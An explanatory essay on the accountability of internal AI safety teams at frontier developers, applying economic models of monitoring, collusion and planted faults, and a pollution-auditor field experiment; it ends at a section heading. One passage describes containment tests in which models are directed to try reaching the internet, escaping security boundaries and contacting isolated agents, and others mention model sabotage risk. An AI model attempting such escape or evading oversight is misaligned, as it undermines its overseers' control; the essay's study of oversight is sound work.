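# Accountability of internal AI oversight teams that are exempt from the rules they enforce

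## Internal oversight teams, their rules and their exemptions

Companies that build the most capable AI models have internal oversight teams to keep the rest of the company within safety rules. These teams write policies on how people may use the models, test new models for dangerous abilities, advise executives on whether to release them, and investigate breaches of the rules. Some of the rules come from law and others from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are examples of such frameworks.

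Some oversight staff are exempt from the rules they enforce. Suppose a developer adds a filter to its model that blocks help with biological weapons. Everyone must use the model with the filter on except the safety team, which may switch it off to find out what the model knows. This raises the question of who checks how the safety team uses that permission. Such permissions can also spread beyond the people who need them. At Anthropic, a flag meant only for internal use switched off both filters of this kind and logging for outside contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

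### The units and what they can stop

Team names differ from company to company, but OpenAI and Anthropic fill roughly the same jobs.

Customers encounter internal oversight through policy enforcement. OpenAI's platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and take enforcement action, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team also works with outside experts to look for weak points in the usage policy, according to the company's Transparency Hub. These teams exercise their power over customers. They pass what they learn to the colleagues who build and test models, but this feedback carries no veto.

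Model testers measure, for instance, whether a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team do this work (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). A bad result can delay a launch. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European AI law, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until it has added safeguards. The testers supply evidence for that decision but do not make it, and they work within the company's management structure. When the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, the company denied it. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said that the research leaders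 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the company's head of safety.

Security staff have the most direct power over their colleagues. They guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Under non-binding plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, nobody has standing access to the weights. Employees have to give a reason and get approval for temporary access. The security team also reviews changes to infrastructure and watches for employees who might steal or sabotage. The plans place an Executive Risk Council, which senior executives sponsor, above the security programmes, so the people who watch for insider threats answer to some of the company's most powerful employees. OpenAI has response teams that investigate safety incidents, look for the root cause and contain the damage.

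Compliance staff compare what the company does with laws, standards and its own framework. Anthropic's compliance team obtains certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a more important role and is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves model deployments, reviews major contracts and receives reports of suspected breaches.

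OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of safety leaders from across the company. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, and that the company's leadership then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI, the committee's members receive regular reports on model assessments and meet the safety and security teams. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust alongside its board, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

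The people who see the models most closely have little power to stop anything. Directors have much more, but they learn about the models mainly from reports that employees write.

### Accountability and independence

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. If any of these parts is missing, little accountability remains. If nobody reads an oversight team's reports, nobody can judge the team's explanation. If a reader can criticise the team but cannot discipline or dismiss anyone, the criticism has no consequence.

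Independence is a separate matter. A team is independent if the people whose work it checks do not control its reporting line or its members' pay and careers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, takes the United States Federal Reserve as a model. Its leaders serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities. Caputo would give AI safety teams similar protection. The company's board would have a say in appointments, and the teams' funding would not depend on the company's growth.

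A team can be independent or accountable without being both. Model testers with fixed terms and their own endowment are independent, but if nobody has the right to read their logs or ask why they passed a model, they are unaccountable and could pass a dangerous one without facing consequences. If the same testers worked under the manager who runs the product launch, she could demand an explanation of every test and fire whoever wrote it. They would then be accountable, but to the person with the strongest interest in a pass.

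### The three lines model

Corporate governance has a standard scheme for separating such roles, the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the model, which most listed companies use and which is especially popular in finance. It is meant to keep teams from duplicating work or leaving risks uncovered. The first line is the staff who provide the product, and they are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is made up of specialists, such as compliance officers, who help the product staff but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations. It checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to the executives. External auditors and public supervisors are outside the company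 and are more independent still.

At an AI developer, the staff who train and release models take the risks, and testers, compliance staff and the advisory group oversee those risks. As of late 2025, there was little oversight beyond this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about whole-company governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. Developers did commission narrower checks, namely security certifications and evaluations of particular model abilities by outside research groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

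The same team can both run a control and check it, as when a safeguards team builds a filter and then reports on how well it works. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments and also receives reports of breaches, which could include a breach in an approval. To guard against the most obvious conflict, Anthropic lets staff report instead to an executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct.

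### Four ways round a rule

A safety rule can fail to bind someone because of a working exemption, an override, a scope gap or a review gap.

A working exemption lets someone do what a rule forbids others because their job requires it. Testers need one because safeguards hide what they are trying to measure, which is what the model can do without them. If a filtered model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns only that the filter caught that question, not what a user would get after defeating the filter or what a thief would get from stolen weights. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic accepted that safety testing may require adjusted safeguards and proposed to compensate by vetting outside partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their intended use.

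Containment tests go further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) argues for training frontier models without live internet access. It then describes how the company directs teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet anyway, escape security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated. The staff who run these tests deliberately cause, under controlled conditions, the attempts that the barriers are meant to stop.

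Investigators also need an exemption from the ordinary duty to tell colleagues what they are doing. Anthropic's 2024 plans include simulated insider attacks and honeypots, which are decoys, such as fake model weights, that an honest employee has no reason to open. Both work badly if staff know about them in advance. An investigator who suspects a colleague of copying weights can hardly consult that colleague before reading the access logs.

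Proper use and abuse of an exemption can look the same. A tester who coaxes weapon instructions out of an unfiltered model for an evaluation leaves much the same transcript as one who wants the instructions. To tell them apart, a reviewer other than the tester needs a log and needs to know what task the permission was for and how long it ran. Anthropic protects its model environments with two-party controls and checks each user's access. These measures govern who gets in, but are less help in judging what an authorised person does once inside.

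An override is an executive's power to decide against the oversight team's advice. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Taken literally, "may" would let managers skip the group, though the company perhaps meant only to describe its usual practice. Some power of override is hard to avoid, because if nobody could overrule the advisory group, its members would have the last word on the company's products and answer to no one for it.

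A scope gap is an activity that a rule does not cover, so it can go ahead without anyone being overruled. The usual example is a model that only the developer's own staff use. The risk processes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight mechanisms. Gomez and colleagues noted that internal use before release also falls largely beyond outside checks. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in practice. By November 2026 it was monitoring all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, although the company is still monitoring itself.

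A gap in a policy's scope can also involve particular people. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its policy so that its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models, no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders". Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. A skilled member of the security team would be a natural example of a sophisticated insider. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026.

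A review gap exists when no one has the duty to check the oversight team's own work. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can therefore confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer signed an approval without having to judge whether it was wise. The gap is only partial, because Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, its own assessments of how dangerous its models are, and outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such a review at other times but had not done so by August 2026, The Next Web reported. Without outside review, readers depend on Anthropic's own account. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency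 but adds that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

### Where the chain of checkers ends

Suppose a company closes a review gap by appointing someone to review the reviewers. That person has power that nobody checks, so the company appoints another reviewer, and the problem recurs. This is the regress problem. If every checker needs a checker, the chain has no natural end, and wherever the company stops, nobody checks the last person.

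Oversight can also be circular, as Caputo found at OpenAI in 2024. The Preparedness team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, the group reported to the leadership, and the board could veto the leadership's decisions. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, after consulting the board, and the board relied on the Preparedness team and the group for the information it needed to restrain the chief executive. If the Preparedness team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. An internal audit team would add another layer of oversight but might not solve the problem, since Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal auditors too.

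A company can publish its oversight reviews and let readers check them, rather than adding another layer of reviewers. In 2025, Anthropic staff wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an outside organization, METR, each reviewed it. Anthropic released the report with both reviews, including criticisms that the authors did not accept. Readers can judge such work to some extent, but they see only what the company releases and have few ways to impose consequences.

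The chain of oversight can also end with people the company does not employ. Caputo thinks that even well-protected internal teams would leave a need for external regulation by a democratic government. A voluntary version began in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but safety researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the actual terms much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors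 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. As long as OpenAI keeps that list, it has some control over what the assessors find out.

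## Formal models of who monitors the monitor

Economists have studied the regress problem with formal models in which a few hypothetical people each choose whatever benefits them most. These models can help identify the conditions under which a chain of monitors works, and a reader can then look for those conditions in a company. They are a poor guide to how the staff of a real AI developer will behave.

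Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics, devoted his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), to this regress. He begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless for a husband to put his wife under guard because he could not trust the guards either. Hurwicz grants that an infinite number of guards is "not usually available", but he thinks Juvenal was too gloomy, since people keep many rules reasonably well.

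Hurwicz explains when enforcement works by separating the game in the rule book from the "true game" that people play. The rule book lists the legal moves. The true game also includes illegal moves, and enforcement succeeds if those are less attractive than the legal ones. For example, a policy may let an executive approve or refuse a model's release only after she reads the test results. In the true game, she can also sign without reading them. Some economists call an outcome self-enforcing if no player gains by changing only her own move (a Nash equilibrium). Hurwicz rejects the term because the comparison leaves out illegal moves, such as signing without reading.

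Hurwicz describes several ways the chain of guards can end. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have ethics that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist but are rare. Voters can also end the chain if the police and their supervisors are both corrupt, by voting out the supervisors who hold elected office. Guards can form a circle, in which the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Self-interest alone may be enough. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The operation advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

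Only some of this applies to an AI developer. The circle of guards works only if each guard's monitoring keeps the next one honest, which Hurwicz assumes. The circle that Caputo found at OpenAI in 2024 did not meet that condition, because the chief executive had appointed some of the guards. A company also has directors instead of voters, and they depend on employees for information. The sting is a better precedent because it required only people outside the corrupt chain who stood to gain by exposing it, not elections or unusually honest people.

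### Monitors who keep the profit

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed an early answer in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They model workers who produce something together, such as two men loading cargo onto a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so either can slack at the other's expense. The team therefore gains from having a monitor who watches the workers and can dismiss them. To stop the monitor from slacking too, Alchian and Demsetz pay her whatever remains after the workers are paid, instead of a fixed wage. She loses money if the workers slack, so she has a reason to do her job properly and does not need a monitor of her own.

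In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), the economist David Rahman identifies a flaw in having a monitor pay wages out of her own profit, which is that she gains by reporting that a worker slacked. If she will never deal with the worker again, she has no reason to check, because the work is already done and an honest report could only cost her money.

The arrangement has a bigger weakness at an AI developer because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million but carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, of which the developer could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million of it, so an overseer who keeps the profit approves the release. Founders and employees with large shareholdings are in roughly this position. Their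 share of the profit encourages them to protect the company's money rather than the lives of outsiders, which a safety team is meant to protect.

### Auditors who collude with managers

A salaried monitor can still collude with the people she watches. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner sees only the output, so a worker with an easy job can slack and blame hard conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the true conditions. She cannot forge evidence, but she can hide it, so when she finds evidence that the job is easy, the worker will pay her to report that she found nothing.

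The owner can pay the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the worker would pay for silence. This prevents bribery but makes supervision more expensive. The owner can also ask for less output when the job appears to be hard, which reduces production but gives the worker less to gain by pretending that an easy job is hard. In either case, the mere possibility of collusion leaves the owner worse off.

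Collusion is harder to prove at an AI developer than in Tirole's model because an AI tester's evidence includes opinions as well as records. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives the results of an experiment as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft information. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon is hard information, which the tester can leave out of her report but cannot easily invent. Her opinion that the explanation would not help a real attacker is soft information, and she can slant it to please a manager without hiding any files.

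*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds an external auditor to a model in which shareholders use an internal auditor to check a manager who knows more about his performance than they do. The internal auditor costs them nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor costs money but never colludes. The shareholders can get the benefit of both by relying on the internal auditor and sending in the external one at random. Auditors are worth having only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose.

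In a model with shareholders, a manager and an auditor, the heaviest possible punishment for the manager is not the best. A manager who faces a larger fine will pay a larger bribe to avoid it, and the shareholders then have to spend more to keep the auditor honest.

**Illustration 1** shows how often outsiders need to check an overseer. Suppose she gains B by keeping quiet about a breach. Outsiders check with probability q, and a check uncovers her silence with probability d, in which case she loses F. Her expected loss is qdF, so the threat deters silence if qdF ≥ B. With B = 200,000, F = 1,000,000 and d = 0.5, the condition is q × 500,000 ≥ 200,000, so outsiders have to check at least two in five cases (q ≥ 0.4).

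With these figures, deterrence can easily fail. If the outsiders have poor access and d falls to 0.2, they have to check every case, and below 0.2 no number of checks is enough. Even checking every case may not be enough if the overseer has little to lose. At d = 0.5, an employee whose only penalty is losing a job worth 300,000 to her expects to lose only 150,000 if outsiders check everything. The problem that Kofman and Lawarree found also appears here. If B is a bribe from a manager and a doubled fine makes him willing to pay 400,000, q has to rise to 0.8.

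At an AI developer, the bribe B is more likely to be a promotion, or shares that gain value if a model ships on time, than cash. For someone with a large shareholding, it could be far more than 200,000. The company may find it easier to raise d, the chance that a check uncovers an overseer's silence, than q, the share of cases checked, for example by keeping logs that the overseer cannot edit. If that raises d to 0.8, outsiders need to check only one case in four. OpenAI's list of employees whom outside assessors may contact freely lowers d if it omits the people who know about a silence. The checks also have to be unpredictable, because an overseer who knows which cases the outsiders will pick can report those honestly and stay quiet about the rest.

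Collusion can also happen before there is anything to hide. *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor to stop looking. In this model, the owner can ignore this danger if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Otherwise she has to tie the supervisor's wage more closely to the supervisor's reports. In a company, an agreement not to look might be a test plan that omits an awkward question. No one would have to falsify a result, so an outside check of the results would find nothing wrong.

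Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest that the owner can make bribery more expensive by hiding from the worker how much the monitor earns for a report. Suppose a worker would lose 300 if the monitor reported him. If he knows that every monitor gets 75 for a report, he can buy silence for 75. Now suppose the owner promises half the monitors 150 and the other half nothing, without telling the worker which is which. A token bribe fails half the time, and the worker then loses 300, so its expected cost is 150. A bribe that always works also costs 150. The average reward is still 75, but the worker's cost has doubled. Ortner and Chassang caution that whether random rewards are best depends on what the players already know about each other.

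### Self-regulators and the threat of government

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, models a profession that polices itself. The model includes financial agents such as brokers, the customers they might cheat, an organisation that acts for the brokers, and a government. The organisation decides how often to investigate brokers and how to punish fraud, aiming to benefit its members. The brokers then compete for customers under that policy.

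The organisation chooses weaker enforcement than the customers would. Its member brokers gain from this even if they never cheat. Roughly speaking, a broker who offers a very cheap contract has more reason to cheat, so customers can trust the offer only if enforcement is strong. Weak enforcement therefore limits price competition among them and protects their profits.

If the government can investigate for itself, the organisation enforces more than it otherwise would, but only just enough to keep the government out. If government inspections are expensive, or the inspectors do not understand the business, a little enforcement is enough.

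Unlike the organisation in the formal model, an AI developer's oversight team works for one company rather than a whole industry, so it is not protecting the profits of competing companies. But the executives who fund the team still have a reason to fund just enough oversight to pre-empt regulation, and to focus it on what regulators can see. If a government cannot test an unreleased AI model, they have little reason to improve oversight of how the company uses that model internally. The formal model does not show how strongly real companies respond to legal threats, which would have to be measured with data.

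### Testing the monitor with planted faults

The discussion so far has mostly set aside the monitor's effort, but an overseer may be lazy without being corrupt. Rahman's 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review* considers a monitor whose work takes tiring effort that nobody else can observe.

In Rahman's example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and he will do the same if she pays for reporting a match. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but also his reason to count. Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he does not. He has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

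In the formal version, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working takes Friday 1 unit of effort, and checking on him takes Robinson 1. Suppose the owner asks Friday to work on 95 days in 100 and secretly asks him to be idle on the other five. She pays Robinson 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting work, and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting idleness. She pays nothing for a wrong report. If Robinson checks, he earns 2 on average, which leaves him with 1 after subtracting his effort. If he doesn't check and always gives the same report, whether work or idleness, he also earns 1 on average. Slightly higher payments therefore make checking his best choice.

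The owner needs some idle days. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the answer without looking and stop checking, and then Friday would slack. The owner can make idle days rarer, but then she must pay Robinson more for spotting one. When Friday is idle one day in a thousand, the payment must be worth 1,000 times the effort of checking. Under what Rahman calls "virtual enforcement", the owner can get as close as she likes to a firm where Friday always works and Robinson hardly ever has to check, as long as she can make very large payments. If payments are limited, she has to accept more idle days.

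Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Suppose Robinson, the monitor, finds an easier way of doing his job. If it changes what he reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation and catch him. If it never changes his reports, whatever the worker, Friday, does, it detects just as much as the old method and the owner has no need to stop it. For example, a model tester can drop half her questions without harm if the other half would always lead to the same report. Robinson has a finite number of methods, so the owner does not face an endless series of shortcuts within shortcuts. The argument relies on an owner who can create every relevant situation. A company can plant only the faults it has thought of, and a tester's shortcut may cause her to miss a danger that no one has imagined.

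**Illustration 2. Planted faults lower the required reward.** Suppose an overseer reviews transcripts of a model at work, each check takes effort she values at 50, and 1 transcript in 1,000 has a fault. If her pay depends on finding faults, she has to earn 50,000 per fault to make checking worthwhile, because 50,000 × 0.001 = 50. If the company plants faults in a further 5 transcripts in 100, the share with a fault rises to 0.051 and the required reward falls to 50/0.051, or about 980.

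The company's total wage bill stays the same. For every 1,000 transcripts, it used to pay 50,000 for one fault, and now it pays about 980 for each of 51 faults. But no single payment is now large enough to be worth much trouble to fake, and the company learns more about the overseer. With one fault per thousand, a report of no faults could come from a careful reviewer with a clean batch or from someone who did nothing. Buechel and Muehlheusser make this point in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* about a division head who reports few violations of a code of conduct, since the number alone need not reveal how well anyone was looking. If the overseer finds 45 of 50 planted faults, the company knows that she catches about nine in ten faults of that type.

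An internal auditor who reports to the board, an outside assessor, or someone similarly placed should plant the faults. The overseer must not do it, because it would know the answers. The worker under review is also unsuitable. Rahman shows that if Friday ran the scheme, he would avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own secret instructions. An executive who wants to launch the model is a bad choice too, since he could plant obvious faults and then praise the team for finding them. Whoever plants the faults needs to keep a sealed list of them so that no fake result ends up in a release decision. The honeypots in Anthropic's 2024 security plans test employees in general. Someone outside the security team would have to place them to test that team in the same way.

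Without a penalty for false alarms, the overseer could flag every transcript and collect the reward for all 51 faults in a thousand without reading anything. To make this no better than honest work, she has to lose about 53 for each sound transcript she flags, since 949 in every 1,000 are sound and 0.949 × 53 is slightly more than the 50 she saves by skipping each check. The penalty should not be much higher. With a penalty of 53, she gains by flagging any transcript that she thinks has more than about a 5 per cent chance of a fault. With a penalty of 980, she would wait until she thought a fault was more likely than not, which is too high a threshold when she is looking for weapon instructions.

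Someone has to examine the alarms to impose the penalty. Ann can skip this work only because nobody else takes money from her till. If a waiter stole on a night when she took nothing, Bob would lose his wage for truthfully reporting the theft. An AI developer's transcripts contain real faults as well as planted ones, and the people who plant faults do not know where the real ones are. A scheme that pays overseers only for finding planted faults would therefore punish them for finding real ones.

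Rahman acknowledges that the scheme also fails if Friday tells Robinson about his instructions. In his basic model the two have no positive reason to share the secret, but the owner cannot stop Robinson from buying it. At a real company, colleagues could also reveal it in ordinary conversation. A planted fault also has to look like a real one. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid losing Friday's output by asking him to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks, instead of being idle. The equivalent in an AI evaluation, such as an odd word in a log, would show that the tester had read the log but not that she could recognise a dangerous answer.

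### Enforcers who are exempt

In all these models, a monitor who escapes the rules is a problem. Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán reached a different conclusion in *Power and Corruption* (2011), a paper in evolutionary biology. Players in their model choose whether to cooperate with the group and whether to punish those who don't or leave that to others, and successful behaviour spreads. According to ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society*, enforcers in the model can fail to cooperate themselves and sidestep punishment when caught.

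A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose members lose 3 points for cooperating, 1 for punishing others, and 5 for being punished. An enforcer who follows the rules loses 4 points, while an ordinary cooperator loses only 3. Everyone would prefer to leave enforcement to someone else, so enforcement dies out, and then cooperation does too. If enforcers may break the rule, they lose only 1 point, and enforcement becomes attractive. Ordinary members still cooperate because they would lose 5 points instead of 3 if they were punished. The group ends up with corrupt enforcers and honest citizens, which is better for it than having no enforcement. The arrangement would fail if every member were an exempt enforcer, because nobody would cooperate.

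Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson earlier described a similar bargain, in which cheaters earn the right to cheat by punishing other cheaters. In Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, the researcher Pete Richerson says permission to cheat compensates punishers for their services. Eldakar compares the arrangement to the mafia, whose victims in effect pay one gang for protection from the others.

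This is a weak argument for exempting anyone at a company, because a company can reward its enforcers with money instead of permission to break rules. An AI developer already pays its safety staff salaries. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) later found much the same for societies: small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise corruption and let honest punishment spread, even if punishers keep their greater power. They also note that societies with little corruption have greater wellbeing.

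The evolutionary model also defines success as cooperation surviving. An enforcer who breaks the rules takes a little from the common pot, and the group can absorb the loss as long as most people contribute. At an AI developer, one exempt person who copied the model's weights could do harm that all the other employees' good behaviour could not make up for.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case on the other side in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He lists eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law. For instance, lawmakers have to publish the rules, make them clear and not demand the impossible. The last is that officials act in line with the rules they have announced. Fuller sees a kind of bargain in which citizens have a reason to obey because the government assures them that it will judge their conduct by the published rules. If officials ignore those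 rules, they destroy that reason.

Fuller's requirement is compatible with some exemptions. A published rule can allow police to drive above the speed limit in an emergency, and an officer who does so follows the rule. Similarly, a safety policy can openly allow named testers to switch off a filter for a particular evaluation. Practice departs from the announced rule if the permission is secret or if people use it for something else. The exemption in *Power and Corruption* is a departure of this kind, because the enforcers punish others for what they do themselves.

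The best case for exempting an AI oversight team is therefore practical: testers need access that the rules would otherwise forbid. This does not justify exempting them from logging, review or punishment for misuse. Fuller's argument adds a reason to keep even the justified exemptions narrow and public. Engineers who see the safety team ignore its own rules are likely to regard exemption as a privilege of rank, and the team needs those engineers to report problems willingly.

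### Which assumptions hold inside a company

Most of the models leave out colleagues, who can either discourage silence or encourage it. In the first illustration, outsiders had to check 40 per cent of cases. If colleagues have a 30 per cent chance of learning that the overseer kept quiet, and she would then lose 400,000 through damage to her reputation, her expected loss is 120,000 even without an outside check, and outsiders need to check only 16 per cent of cases. But colleagues who want to launch the model may resent honesty more than silence. If reporting the breach would lose her goodwill and promotions worth 100,000, silence is in effect worth 300,000 to her, and outsiders have to check 60 per cent of cases if keeping quiet would not damage her reputation.

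*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* models a similar interaction between a central authority and ordinary members who can punish each other. Central punishment stops working well once some members can bribe the authority. A weaker authority then does better than a stronger one, because a strong authority displaces punishment by the members themselves. The bribery in this model is cruder than anything likely at an AI developer, but the result still applies to a company that sends every safety concern through one powerful office. If that office depends on the executives, other employees need another way to act on what they see.

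Misconduct by an oversight team often comes to light through whistleblowing, which brings the risk of retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a principal who relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene against an agent. Suppose a board investigates a team only after a complaint. The team's manager can then treat every investigation as proof that somebody talked, and if only four people knew about the problem, he can threaten all four in advance. The board hears nothing and concludes that all is well. It can protect its informants by sometimes investigating without a complaint and sometimes not acting on one. If it investigates three teams in ten at random, an investigation no longer proves that anyone talked. This approach wastes some effort and leaves some real complaints unanswered for a time, which is hard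 to accept if the complaint is about a dangerous model.

Reputation also makes the large rewards in Rahman's model more realistic. He notes that the payments can stand for a person's future prospects, so a tester does not need a bonus of 1,000 times her effort if she expects a long career that depends on being accurate. Career rewards work better for staff with prospects outside the company, because a tester whose next job depends on her current manager will care about that manager's opinion of her. Long careers in one place also make it easier for people to repay favours, and therefore to collude without money.

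The hardest assumption to meet is that the owner wants the truth. Tirole's owner, Kofman and Lawarree's shareholders and Ann in her restaurant all lose money when the monitor fails, and they keep to the contract they have offered. An executive with a launch date to meet may prefer not to learn what the monitor finds. Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, does allow the owner and the supervisor to collude against the worker, and finds that the firm does best by preventing every form of collusion. That conclusion considers only the firm's interests, but at an AI developer some of the possible victims are members of the public who have no contract with it.

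Random checks and planted faults help only if the person who runs them wants accurate results and acts on them. In a field experiment in India, a package of changes that included re-checks of their work made pollution auditors report more truthfully, but the results went to a regulator who wanted accurate figures. A chief executive could run the same checks on a safety team, learn that it misses half the planted faults, and launch the model anyway.

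## Experiments on auditors with conflicts of interest

In most formal models, a monitor who sends a false report knows that it is false. Real auditors can misreport deliberately, for example by recording a reading they never took, but they can also be unconsciously biased, reaching a slanted judgement and believing it. An auditor who knows she is lying may stop if she expects to be caught, but one who believes her judgement is right sees no reason to fear being caught.

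### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on deliberate misreporting comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. An auditor who filed false reports could lose her licence, but the regulator hardly reviewed the reports because it thought they were too inaccurate to use. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some readings.

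The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

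Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked plants under both systems so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. This clustering suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention, since careless measurement would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit.

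Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as auditors recorded 39 per cent of plants as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of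 readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Accurate auditing changed what plants did only where they could expect serious punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

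### Why the experiment cannot show which change worked

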